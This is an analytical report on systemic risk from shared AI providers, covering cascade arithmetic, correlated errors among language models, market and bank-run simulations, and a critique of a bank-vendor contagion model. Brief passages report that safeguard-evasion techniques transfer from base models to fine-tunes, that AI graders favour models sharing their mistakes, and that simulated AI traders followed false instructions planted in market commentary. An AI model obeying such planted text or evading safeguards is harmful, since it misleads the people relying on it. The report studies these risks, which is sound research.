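Suppose three providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. One fails, and its users split evenly between the other two. Each of those then faces 70 + 35 = 105% of its capacity, so both fail as well. If all three had been running at 60%, the remaining two would each face 60 + 30 = 90% and keep working.

The tipping point for three equal providers is two-thirds of capacity. For n equal providers it is (n − 1)/n, which is 50% for two and 90% for ten, so a market with many providers can run closer to full capacity as long as none is much bigger than the others. If the failed provider is twice as big as each of the other two, the tipping point is 50%, and running at 60% is no longer safe. At 60%, the big provider was handling 120 units of work. After it fails, each of the others has its own 60 units plus 60 from the failed provider, but capacity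 for only 100.

A branching ratio describes overload poorly, because a slightly higher load can change the number of further failures from none to all. Load also varies during the day. A provider that averages 50% of capacity may be above two-thirds on a weekday morning in America, so the same fault could be harmless at night but start a cascade at 10am. Microsoft's email gateways failed in a similar way in November 2026.

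The calculation probably overstates the danger, since it assumes that all of the failed provider's users switch at once. If the other two providers were running at 70% of capacity, they could handle the extra load as long as no more than about 86% of those users switched. A provider can also turn away the new users and keep serving its existing customers. That stops the cascade but leaves the users it turns away without a model, even if they had paid for a backup.

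Backups create this link between providers. A hospital that switches automatically to a second provider is safer if few others do the same. If every organisation does it, the second provider needs enough idle capacity for all of them, which somebody has to pay for.

### Why the data rarely settle the question

When several organisations fail at about the same time, an observer can seldom tell whether one event hit them all or the failure spread from one to another. Nagaraj and Lee connect this to the reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski described in 1993. If the members of a group behave alike, data on their average behaviour may not show whether they influence each other or are all responding to the same surroundings.

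An example from the model of agents that copy each other has two fleets, each with a 1% chance of a common shock.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock, M | 100 | 50 |
| Average own loss, m | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copying, λ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average loss in ordinary times | 1 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
| Average loss during a shock | 101 | 50.5/0.5 = 101 |

These two large fleets have the same average losses, so no one could distinguish them from those averages alone, even with a century of records. But a rule that stopped agents from copying each other would halve the losses in fleet B without changing those in fleet A.

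The outages of 3 September 2026 are a real case of the same problem, because start times alone cannot show whether ChatGPT failed from overload or a separate fault. Request logs would help distinguish the two, because a jump in ChatGPT's traffic before its first errors would point to overload.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that to separate the explanations, researchers need changes that affect some agents for reasons unrelated to the rest, not more of the usual data. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was close to such a change. It was caused by a government order, which ruled out shared equipment and high traffic as the cause, and a slowdown at another company immediately afterwards would have been a sign of overload. But the test was weak because the model was three days old and many requests went to an older model from the same company.

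Providers could run better tests by sending each update to a random group of customers first. If an update was faulty, extra errors among the customers who had it would measure the common shock. Extra errors among organisations that dealt with those customers but didn't yet have the update would measure contagion.

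## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A hospital that uses one AI model to check another's answers is relying on the two to make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In tests, models from different companies choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, and several studies find that the most capable models' mistakes are the most alike. Researchers call these correlated errors. Any estimate of the risk from silent failures needs a rate for correlated errors, because that rate determines how much protection a second model gives.

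### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave the first precise treatment of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They asked whether it could do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithmic ranking from a single vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithms are good enough that both firms will choose them, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

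The harm comes from the second hire, because if both firms use the same list, the second firm has to take the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. An independent evaluator would reassess the remaining candidates and might spot a good one the first firm overlooked. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time and human evaluators do so 57% of the time, each firm gains by using the algorithm. But when both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total on average, compared with 2.48 when both use human evaluators. The loss is tiny in this example, and an algorithm that was right 61% of the time would remove it.

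*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same person, and divides this by the rate that independent errors would produce. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, independent errors would make both fail the same 1% of people. If both fail the same 4% of people, the ratio is 4.

On three datasets used to test algorithms for fairness, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. The effect depended on how developers adapted the model, and adding a simple classifier on top of an unchanged model made failures more uniform than retraining the model did. The ratio is hard to compare between systems of different accuracy, because two identical systems have a ratio of 10 if they fail 10% of people and 100 if they fail 1%.

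### Removing the agreement that accuracy produces

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%. A measure of shared mistakes has to correct for this agreement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. It uses published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

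| | Helm (Stanford University) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if models chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement, even between models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A hospital that bought both for safety could rarely have detected these shared errors by comparing the models' answers.

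Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For questions with four options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

because two independent models that are both wrong have a one in three chance of choosing the same wrong option. Two models that are 90% accurate should agree on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is 0.46. Two models that are only 50% accurate should agree on 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement gives a score of 0.85. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so that a near-tie counts for less than a firm choice.

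Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with others in its band from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. They also had nine models mark other models' written answers. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. An organisation that used one AI model to audit another could therefore overrate a model that makes similar mistakes to the auditor.

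### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Both measures treat every question as equally hard and every wrong option as equally tempting. In real exams, some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models with nothing in common could choose the same one. To test how much this matters, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some fell from strongly positive to slightly negative.

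That doesn't prove that the models fail independently, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model gets a question wrong because of a shared weakness, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added other companies' models. They concluded that the Helm data can't show whether the models fail independently. The Hugging Face data have more varied models, which cluster by developer and model family, so at least some of that correlation is real. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

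Two models may both miss a hard-to-recognise disease because the case is hard for every model or because the two share training. The result is the same for the patient, but adding a model with a different training history might help only if shared training is the cause.

Studies with stricter baselines still find shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond what that would predict. They also measured how similar each pair's writing was by compressing the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement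 averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. A buyer could measure this similarity without knowing any correct answers, but its link to shared failure is weak (the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure is about −0.22).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models on judging which of two answers was better, provides the best evidence that leading models share blind spots. An error correlation of 0 means two models' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with downloadable weights. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the downloadable models, barely changed the correlation between leading models. The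 pattern was weaker in a second dataset, where the Gemini models' errors were about as correlated as those of the downloadable models.

Multiple-choice tests can also create correlations between models' errors that would not exist in practical use. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Such a preference has no effect when a model writes its answers in full.

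### What is a second opinion worth?

Statisticians have a simple formula for the value of overlapping opinions. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.42, no number of models is worth more than about 2.4 independent ones.

Three studies from 2026 supply values for ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, five models classified software. *Wavering Oracles* compared the answers of seven models to questions with known answers.

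| Study | Models | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *Wavering Oracles* | 7 | 0.285 | 2.6 |

The forecasting models were old by 2026, but comparing them with people is still useful. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three forecasters are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

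For rare failures, ρ is also close to b, the fraction of failures that are shared in the formula nuclear engineers use for backup systems. A b of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore a reasonable first guess for silent failures in a pair of leading models. It is only a guess because nobody has shown that models' mistakes overlap as much at work as they do on tests.

This overlap also makes voting less accurate. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 15 models to a vote on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but those that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Wavering Oracles*, the best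 model was also more accurate than the vote, at 95.3% to 88.6%.

The evidence for using different models is slightly stronger for computer code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting produced less than half the gain it would have if failures had been independent, and no group of models beat the best single model. But programs by different models failed together less often than programs by the same model. An organisation that doesn't know which model will be best on its own cases may still gain something from using several.

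Disagreement between models is probably more useful than a vote, because staff can use it to choose which cases to check. Agreement is a poor reason to skip the check, since two models can give the same wrong answer. In a very small comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer to ten of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected from their general habits.

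### AI traders that lean the same way

Exam results cannot show what happens when models' decisions affect each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated share trading. In their first experiment, seven models received the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

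They then split each model's trades into its response to the gap, which pushes the price towards the true value, and everything else, which they call the non-corrective part. Across the 21 possible pairs of models, the non-corrective parts were more correlated when the models were more capable, whether they measured capability by an exam or by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

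This correlation sets a floor under the benefit of adding models. The variance of the average non-corrective trade of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single model, which was 0.021. The second term doesn't depend on N and came to 0.010, so ρ was a little under 0.5. Averaging two models gives a variance of about 0.016 and averaging eight gives 0.011, whereas eight independent models would give 0.003. A common shock leaves the same kind of floor under the losses of a large group.

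The experiment was small, and its finding about providers is the weakest. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. Three pairs could easily be too few to detect the modest company effect that Kim and colleagues found in much larger datasets. The link with capability is also less certain than it looks, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Several of the models were small or old, including Llama 3.2 3B, and even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was well behind the best models of late 2026.

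The non-corrective part is also not necessarily a mistake. All the models saw the same trends and analysts' views, and sensible responses to these would count as correlation. More capable models may have interpreted this information better.

In the second experiment, AI traders traded a single stock alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's error was the largest because it traded the most cautiously, so the price took longer to correct.

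The third experiment added market commentary. In each round, every AI trader read the same eight comments, which all falsely claimed that the share's stated fair value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. Adding AI traders now made prices less accurate. The average error in a market with only AI traders was five to seven times as large as in one with only random traders. The proportion of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

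This is good evidence that the same agents can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on the information they share. It is weaker evidence on whether buying from several providers would help, because each simulated market contained copies of a single model. The agents were also partly following instructions in the comments on how to trade. Ross and colleagues' theory predicts that mixing providers would give little protection here, because every model would still read the same comments.

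### Runs on funds and banks

Copies of one model don't always act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund that could survive a few withdrawals but might collapse if everyone left (*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, European Central Bank).

The investors that were simple programs trained by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was healthy. During training, staying sometimes lost them everything while leaving always paid a little, so they learned to leave every time. Language models did not withdraw from a healthy fund, but when its condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions split because some predicted that the others would leave and some that they would stay. Economic theory allows either outcome in that range, and the instructions didn't favour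 one. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their predictions converged and they acted alike. A regulator therefore can't infer how similarly agents will behave just from knowing that they run on the same model.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) got a worse result from a longer game called FRAIL. Fifteen AI depositors decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. The bank paid them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal left it weaker. Nobody told the agents to cause trouble, but 27 of 35 banks (77%) failed. In a second game, lenders decided whether to renew a borrower's loans, and 29 of 35 borrowers (83%) defaulted. In a crowdfunding game, where hesitation did little damage, only 8 of 35 runs (23%) failed.

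The depositors in each game were copies of one model, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. Four of the seven models lost all five banks. DeepSeek's agents saved all five, but in the lending game they lost all five borrowers. A bank whose customers all used DeepSeek might look very safe until it needed to renew its own loans. The researchers did not test mixed groups, which would have shown whether a few agents less prone to withdrawing can stop a run by the others.

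Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was possible but avoidable, and ran only five games for each model, so the failure rates are not forecasts. The effect of changing the rules is more informative. When depositors could form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw without notice, the share of banks that failed fell from 77% to 26%, although every bank still failed in the games played by one of the two GPT models.

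### What fine-tunes inherit

Kim and colleagues' data give some idea of how many of a base model's mistakes a fine-tune keeps. When a Llama model that can read images and a related text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. That is probably near the upper end for fine-tunes, since training a model to read images need not change much of what it knows about law or medicine.

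Fine-tuned models also inherit safety weaknesses from their base models. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that techniques developed to get around a base model's safeguards worked significantly better on its fine-tunes than techniques developed on unrelated models. A weakness in a popular base model may therefore affect many products whose makers may never have tested for it. Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on specialist data, such as cybersecurity material, weakened some models' safeguards while their scores for general ability stayed about the same, so a supplier that checked only those scores would not notice the change.

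A centrality calculation needs the share of a base model's faults that a fine-tune keeps, and these results don't provide it. In the earlier example, if a fine-tune inherited half of a flaw, provider P2's impact would be 0.475, midway between the figures for inheriting none and all of it. Bommasani and colleagues' mixed results suggest that the share depends on the training method, so a regulator would need to test different kinds of fine-tune separately.

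### When sharing one model is better

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people worry too much about monoculture. The most common objection is that if every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, the same people will be shut out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If one firm hires the top candidate on a shared list, the next hires the runner-up, and as many people find work as before. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how much overall welfare firms could lose in one model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk there.

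In simulations by Kim and colleagues, agreement between hiring models hurt some applicants and helped others. When each of 20 firms chose its AI model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. But when firms competed to fill a fixed number of posts, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose between them.

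This defence relies on the number of jobs being fixed, and medicine has no equivalent. If one hospital's model misses a tumour, no other patient gains a diagnosis. A patient who goes to a second hospital with the same model will probably get the same wrong answer.

Even so, a shared model can be the safer choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose that two hospitals use different models, each of which misses 10% of tumours. The share of tumours that both miss is

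0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

Suppose two hospitals use different models that each miss 10% of diagnoses. If the models' errors are independent, both hospitals would miss the diagnosis for 1% of patients, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.42, both would miss it for 4.8%. At that correlation, if both hospitals instead used one better model that missed 4%, more patients would get a correct diagnosis at the first hospital and fewer would be missed at both. Both benefits hold whenever the correlation between the weaker models' errors is above a third. Some measured correlations are above a third and others are below it, so whether sharing the better model would reduce the number of patients missed at both hospitals depends on which two models they would otherwise have used.

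Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms of equal quality can contain more information than one. They suggest combining them into a single shared system, though they doubt that this is practical. Voting among language models, which is one way to combine them, has given poor results. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm. The same could be true of other faults, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, and hospitals that all use the same model can't find it by comparing their results with those of a different model.

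## What have the first simulations of AI provider failure found?

In the simulations by Ross and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, AI models acted as traders, depositors and lenders. A simulation of provider failure has to treat the models as suppliers, whose faults can affect banks even when the banks make sensible decisions. Alex Leytes, who works for NICE Actimize, a seller of financial crime detection software to banks, built one in September 2026 for *Cyber-Financial Contagion*. In it, an attack on one leading AI vendor costs the banking system an average of $1.6 trillion. That figure assumes that an attack spreads between vendors and that a bank with faulty software passes on credit losses, and there is little evidence for either assumption.

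### From an infected vendor to a failed bank

All the data are synthetic. There are 60 vendors, some of which provide foundation models while others host models or manage data. They serve 220 banks, including 13 very large global banks. Vendors and banks are connected by 2,476 service links, so the average bank buys from about 11 vendors. The largest vendor serves 194 banks and the median vendor serves 32. Another 1,400 links represent lending between banks.

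An attacker compromises one vendor, and the simulation then repeats four steps for up to 30 days:

1. Each infected vendor infects every other vendor that shares a customer with it with probability 10%. It has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.
2. Each infected vendor may damage the banks it serves. A hit is more likely if the bank relies heavily on that vendor and on AI in general. It raises the bank's impairment, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between 0.10 and 0.35.
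3. A bank whose impairment reaches 0.40 passes losses to its counterparties, in effect the banks that have lent to it. Each loses 55% of its loan multiplied by the borrower's impairment.
4. A bank defaults if the losses reaching it exceed 94% of its capital. It then counts as fully impaired.

For example, if a bank with an impairment of 0.5 owes another bank $10 billion, the lender loses 10 × 0.55 × 0.5 = $2.75 billion. The last two steps resemble Furfine's threshold model. The model represents forced sales only by taking 6% off the default threshold, and no asset prices fall.

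Leytes ranked the vendors by criticality, a score that also determines how many customers each vendor tends to attract, and ran the simulation 150 times from different starting points.

| Starting vendor | Most vendors infected at once | Impaired banks | Defaults | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Middle-ranked | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low-ranked | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

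The table shows averages. The loss in the top row is about a quarter of all the capital in the synthetic banking system. In the bottom row, 12 banks have damaged software but nobody loses money, which suggests that the losses come almost entirely from defaults.

Compromising two of the top five vendors at once impaired 187 banks and cost $3,021 billion, slightly less than twice the loss from compromising one. Compromising ten low-ranked vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks and cost almost nothing. Leytes concludes that the danger comes from concentration, not the number of vendors. Leytes also describes 27 as an order of magnitude below 128, but it is about a fifth of 128.

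Doubling the repair time at a top vendor raised the number of impaired banks from 128 to 152 and the loss by 45%, to $2,342 billion. Leytes also reports that the number of impaired banks is convex in repair time, meaning that each extra day of delay impairs more banks than the day before, and recommends binding repair targets for the most important vendors. But if the relationship is convex, repairing faster than normal would help very little. Doubling the normal repair time added 24 banks, so cutting it to a quarter could spare at most 18, leaving at least 110 impaired.

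### Do vendors infect each other?

The first assumption is that an infection can pass between any two vendors with a customer in common. Leytes calculates the reproduction number, which is what epidemiologists call the branching ratio at the start of an outbreak, as

R₀ = αk/γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 ≈ 22.8

where α is the daily chance of infecting a neighbouring vendor, k is the average number of neighbours and γ is the daily chance of recovery. For measles, one of the most infectious diseases known, the usual range is 12 to 18. To bring R₀ below one, the daily chance of infection would have to be under 0.44% instead of 10%. The value of k is doubtful too. The average vendor serves 2,476/60 ≈ 41 banks, so Leytes may have used the number of customers by mistake. Vendors with this many customers would nearly all share at least one with each other, which would put k close to its maximum of 59.

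Two vendors that sell to the same bank may have no technical connection. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks move between vendors through shared code and login systems, and calls the rule linking vendors with a common customer a simplification. A shared foundation model would be a better reason to link two vendors, but a flaw in it would reach both on the first day, as a common shock.

The results are also hard to reconcile with such a high reproduction number. If nearly every outbreak spread to most vendors, its starting point would hardly matter, yet outbreaks from low-ranked vendors peaked at an average of six infections. The outbreak that started from ten low-ranked vendors is even harder to explain. Suppose each had only one customer. That bank would typically buy from about ten other vendors, so the ten infected vendors would have roughly 100 chances to infect another on the first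 day. The probability that none of those chances would lead to an infection is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The outbreak should then have grown much like one from a top vendor, but it impaired only 27 banks. Perhaps the code differs from the published rules. This would be easy to check, because Leytes released the code with the paper and the whole set of experiments takes about two minutes on a laptop.

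None of the published runs switches off the spread between vendors, but the model's rules indicate roughly what would happen without it. The 128 banks become impaired in an outbreak that infects 43 of the 60 vendors at once, including about eight of the average bank's eleven. Without the spread, each bank would have a single infected supplier. One hit can't raise a bank's impairment above 0.35, so the bank would need at least two hits before it passed on any losses. If an infected supplier has a 10% chance of hitting a bank each day, the chance of two hits before the supplier recovers is only about one in ten. That chance rises to more than nine in ten if all eleven suppliers become infected at some point. Without the spread, the trillion-dollar loss would therefore probably be much smaller.

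If a bank had only one infected supplier, the advice to repair vendors quickly would still hold, and might matter even more. Halving the repair time would roughly halve the expected number of hits. In the full model, a bank's other infected suppliers can keep damaging it after the first vendor has recovered.

Only part of the claim about concentration would hold. A vendor with 194 customers can harm more banks than one with 32, but this follows from the simulation's inputs and is not a finding. If ten vendors each had 32 customers chosen at random from the 220 banks, together they would reach about 174 banks, nearly as many as the largest vendor. The contrast between one large vendor and ten small ones therefore depends on how small the ten are.

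### Does faulty software make a bank default?

The second assumption affects the losses even more. In the basic model, an impaired bank passes credit losses to its lenders even if it has missed no payment. The faulty software never reduces the bank's own capital, so the bank absorbs none of the damage before its lenders do. In the clearing models of Eisenberg and Noe, by contrast, a bank's equity absorbs losses first.

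Without this step, no bank would default and the loss would be zero, however many banks had damaged software. A bank can default only because of losses from other banks, so the first default requires lenders to lose money on a borrower that is impaired but has not defaulted.

Eight defaults seem high even with the assumption. If each loan were within the Basel limit of 25% of the lender's core capital, a full default would cost the lender at most 0.55 × 25%, or about 14%, of that capital. The lender would fail after seven such defaults, or after 14 borrowers had an impairment of 0.5. The average bank in the simulation has lent to only about six others, so the banks that fail must have far more borrowers than average, or loans above the limit.

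A bank with faulty software is more likely to pay late than to never pay. Large payments between banks usually go through real-time gross settlement, in which the central bank moves money from one bank's account to another's, one payment at a time. According to *Loan and nonloan flows in the Australian interbank network* (2012), a payment in Australia's system settles only if the paying bank has enough money in its account, and banks can borrow from the central bank during the day. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 50, and B needs that money to pay Bank C. If A's software fails, B has to wait or borrow, and C may have to wait too. Once A's software works again, all three can settle, and nobody has lost the 50. Banks need cash rather than equity to get through such a delay, so a good simulation would follow queues of delayed payments hour by hour.

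A delay can still become a crisis if it lasts long enough or stops the settlement system. The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure*, part of the British government's risk register, covers a fault at a firm that processes transactions for the rest of the financial system. Many of the systems such firms run have no substitute, and the Cabinet Office warns that a sustained outage could threaten the country's financial stability. An AI vendor whose failure could stop such a firm might therefore matter more than one that serves 194 ordinary banks, but the simulation doesn't include settlement firms.

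Silent failures are a more plausible route to credit losses. A corrupted model could approve bad loans or miss fraud for weeks, and the bank would eventually take the losses. Leytes mentions this possibility, but the simulation treats outages, tampering and data theft as the same kind of damage. Its rules also don't let a bank's impairment fall after its vendors recover. A six-hour outage would therefore have the same effect as a month of corrupted credit decisions.

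*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* offers a simple way to separate the parts of this problem:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle term depends on how much the AI system can do without a person's approval. The simulation assumes both the first failure and the path from that failure to harm, and the path is the part that most needs evidence. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that cyber incidents are usually costly but not systemic unless they strike a financial system already under stress. The CrowdStrike outage fits that view, since it disrupted large US banks without causing any of them to default.

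### Herding and lost skills

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate a different danger. In their model, investors use AI to decide what to buy, and their errors overlap. Their trades move prices, and the new prices affect the real economy and become training data for the next round of predictions. Meng and Chen measure the strength of this feedback as

r = φρβ/λ′

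where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ measures how much their signals have in common, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to underlying values, and λ′ is price impact, or how far an order moves the price. Losses in a crash are then 1/(1 − r) times as large as they would be without AI. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes those losses 18–54% larger.

The calibration provides only weak evidence. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which multiply to 0.118. An r between 0.15 and 0.35 then requires a λ′ between about 0.78 and 0.34. Unless the range also allows for errors in the other three estimates, the difference between 18% and 54% comes entirely from price impact.

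The estimates of φ and β also have problems. Meng and Chen infer the use of AI from how similar investors' portfolios have become, using the quarterly filings of 10,957 US investment managers. Portfolios can also converge because managers follow the same index or fashion. They estimate β from how long prices stay away from underlying values, and acknowledge that this doesn't show what causes the gap. This matters because their model has no amplification if β is zero, however similar the AI signals are.

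The paper also contradicts itself when explaining the equation. It defines λ as the inverse of market depth, so a fall in λ means the market has become deeper and can absorb larger orders. But when AI lowers λ in the model, the paper describes the market as thinner and uses this to explain why r rises. A deeper market should normally weaken a feedback loop that works through prices.

Meng and Chen have some evidence that AI users make errors together. In a leveraged market, investors sell at different speeds in a crisis, so their returns should spread out. For AI users, the variance of the differences between their returns was 1.08 times as large in stressed periods as in calm ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. For other investors, the ratio was 1.41. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but they acknowledge that quarterly data and few crises make it a weak test.

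Their idea about dependence is more useful than their numbers for thinking about provider failure. People who let AI make decisions gradually lose the skill to make them unaided, so going back becomes harder the longer they rely on it. Once investors in the model have converged on AI, conditions that would have prevented the convergence are not enough to reverse it. The same process would make AI harder to replace at a hospital or a bank. A fallback that relies on experienced staff may work well in the first year and poorly in the fifth, even though the written plan hasn't changed. Leytes has no equivalent, because the simulated banks can't switch to staff or another vendor.

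### Which results could a supervisor use?

Leytes says the numbers are not forecasts for real institutions. They are still useful for comparing scenarios under fixed rules. For example, compromising a second vendor added more to the average loss than doubling the repair time did. A supervisor could check whether that order holds with no infection between vendors, and again when only defaulted banks pass on losses. In the second case every loss is zero, so the supervisor would learn that the ranking depended on the assumption about which banks pass on losses.

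The simulated market may be less concentrated than the real one. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, reports that three providers account for 44% of the third-party AI models at UK financial firms. In the simulation, the top three vendors can have at most 3 × 194 = 582 of the 2,476 service links, or 24%. Models and service links are different units, so this is only a rough comparison. Lower concentration would tend to make the simulation understate the danger, whereas its rules for infection and credit losses probably overstate it.

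Leytes also offers supervisors an early-warning system, which combines two standard machine-learning methods to identify vendors whose failure would spread. Its area under the curve was 0.817, compared with 0.805 for the best simpler method and 0.5 for guessing. But the same simulator generated the failures and determined which ones spread, using a formula in which a cascade becomes more likely with the severity of the incident, the vendor's criticality and its repair time. The score therefore mainly shows that the system can recover a pattern Leytes built into the data. On a second synthetic network drawn from the same distributions, the score fell to 0.791.

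To replace the assumption about credit losses, researchers would have to trace how a particular fault could cost a particular bank money. Safety engineers do this kind of tracing with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how they map who controls each process and what feedback those people receive, then work out how a wrong or missing action could lead to a loss. In one example, a model error, an opaque system and too much trust in automation combine to deprive someone of benefits. For a bank's fraud filter, researchers would ask who would notice that it was letting bad payments through, how soon, and whether that person could stop them. The answers would show at which banks a vendor's fault could plausibly lead to a loss, but not how probable that loss is.

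Simulations can also be checked against past events. Funcas bases its scenarios on four, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. A supervisor could run a simulation with the vendors and banks affected by the outage and see whether it reproduced widespread disruption without any bank defaults. If it produced eight defaults, the first thing to change would be the rule that converts software faults into credit losses.

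## How would a failure spread between hospitals, finance and infrastructure?

Leytes's simulation contains only banks and their vendors. But banks and hospitals both need electricity, and hospitals also need prompt payment from insurers, so trouble in one sector can spread to another. Researchers have modelled these links between whole sectors, between physical networks and between individual firms. They have also measured the damage from several cyberattacks that spread between organisations, though none began with an AI model.

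### Whole sectors

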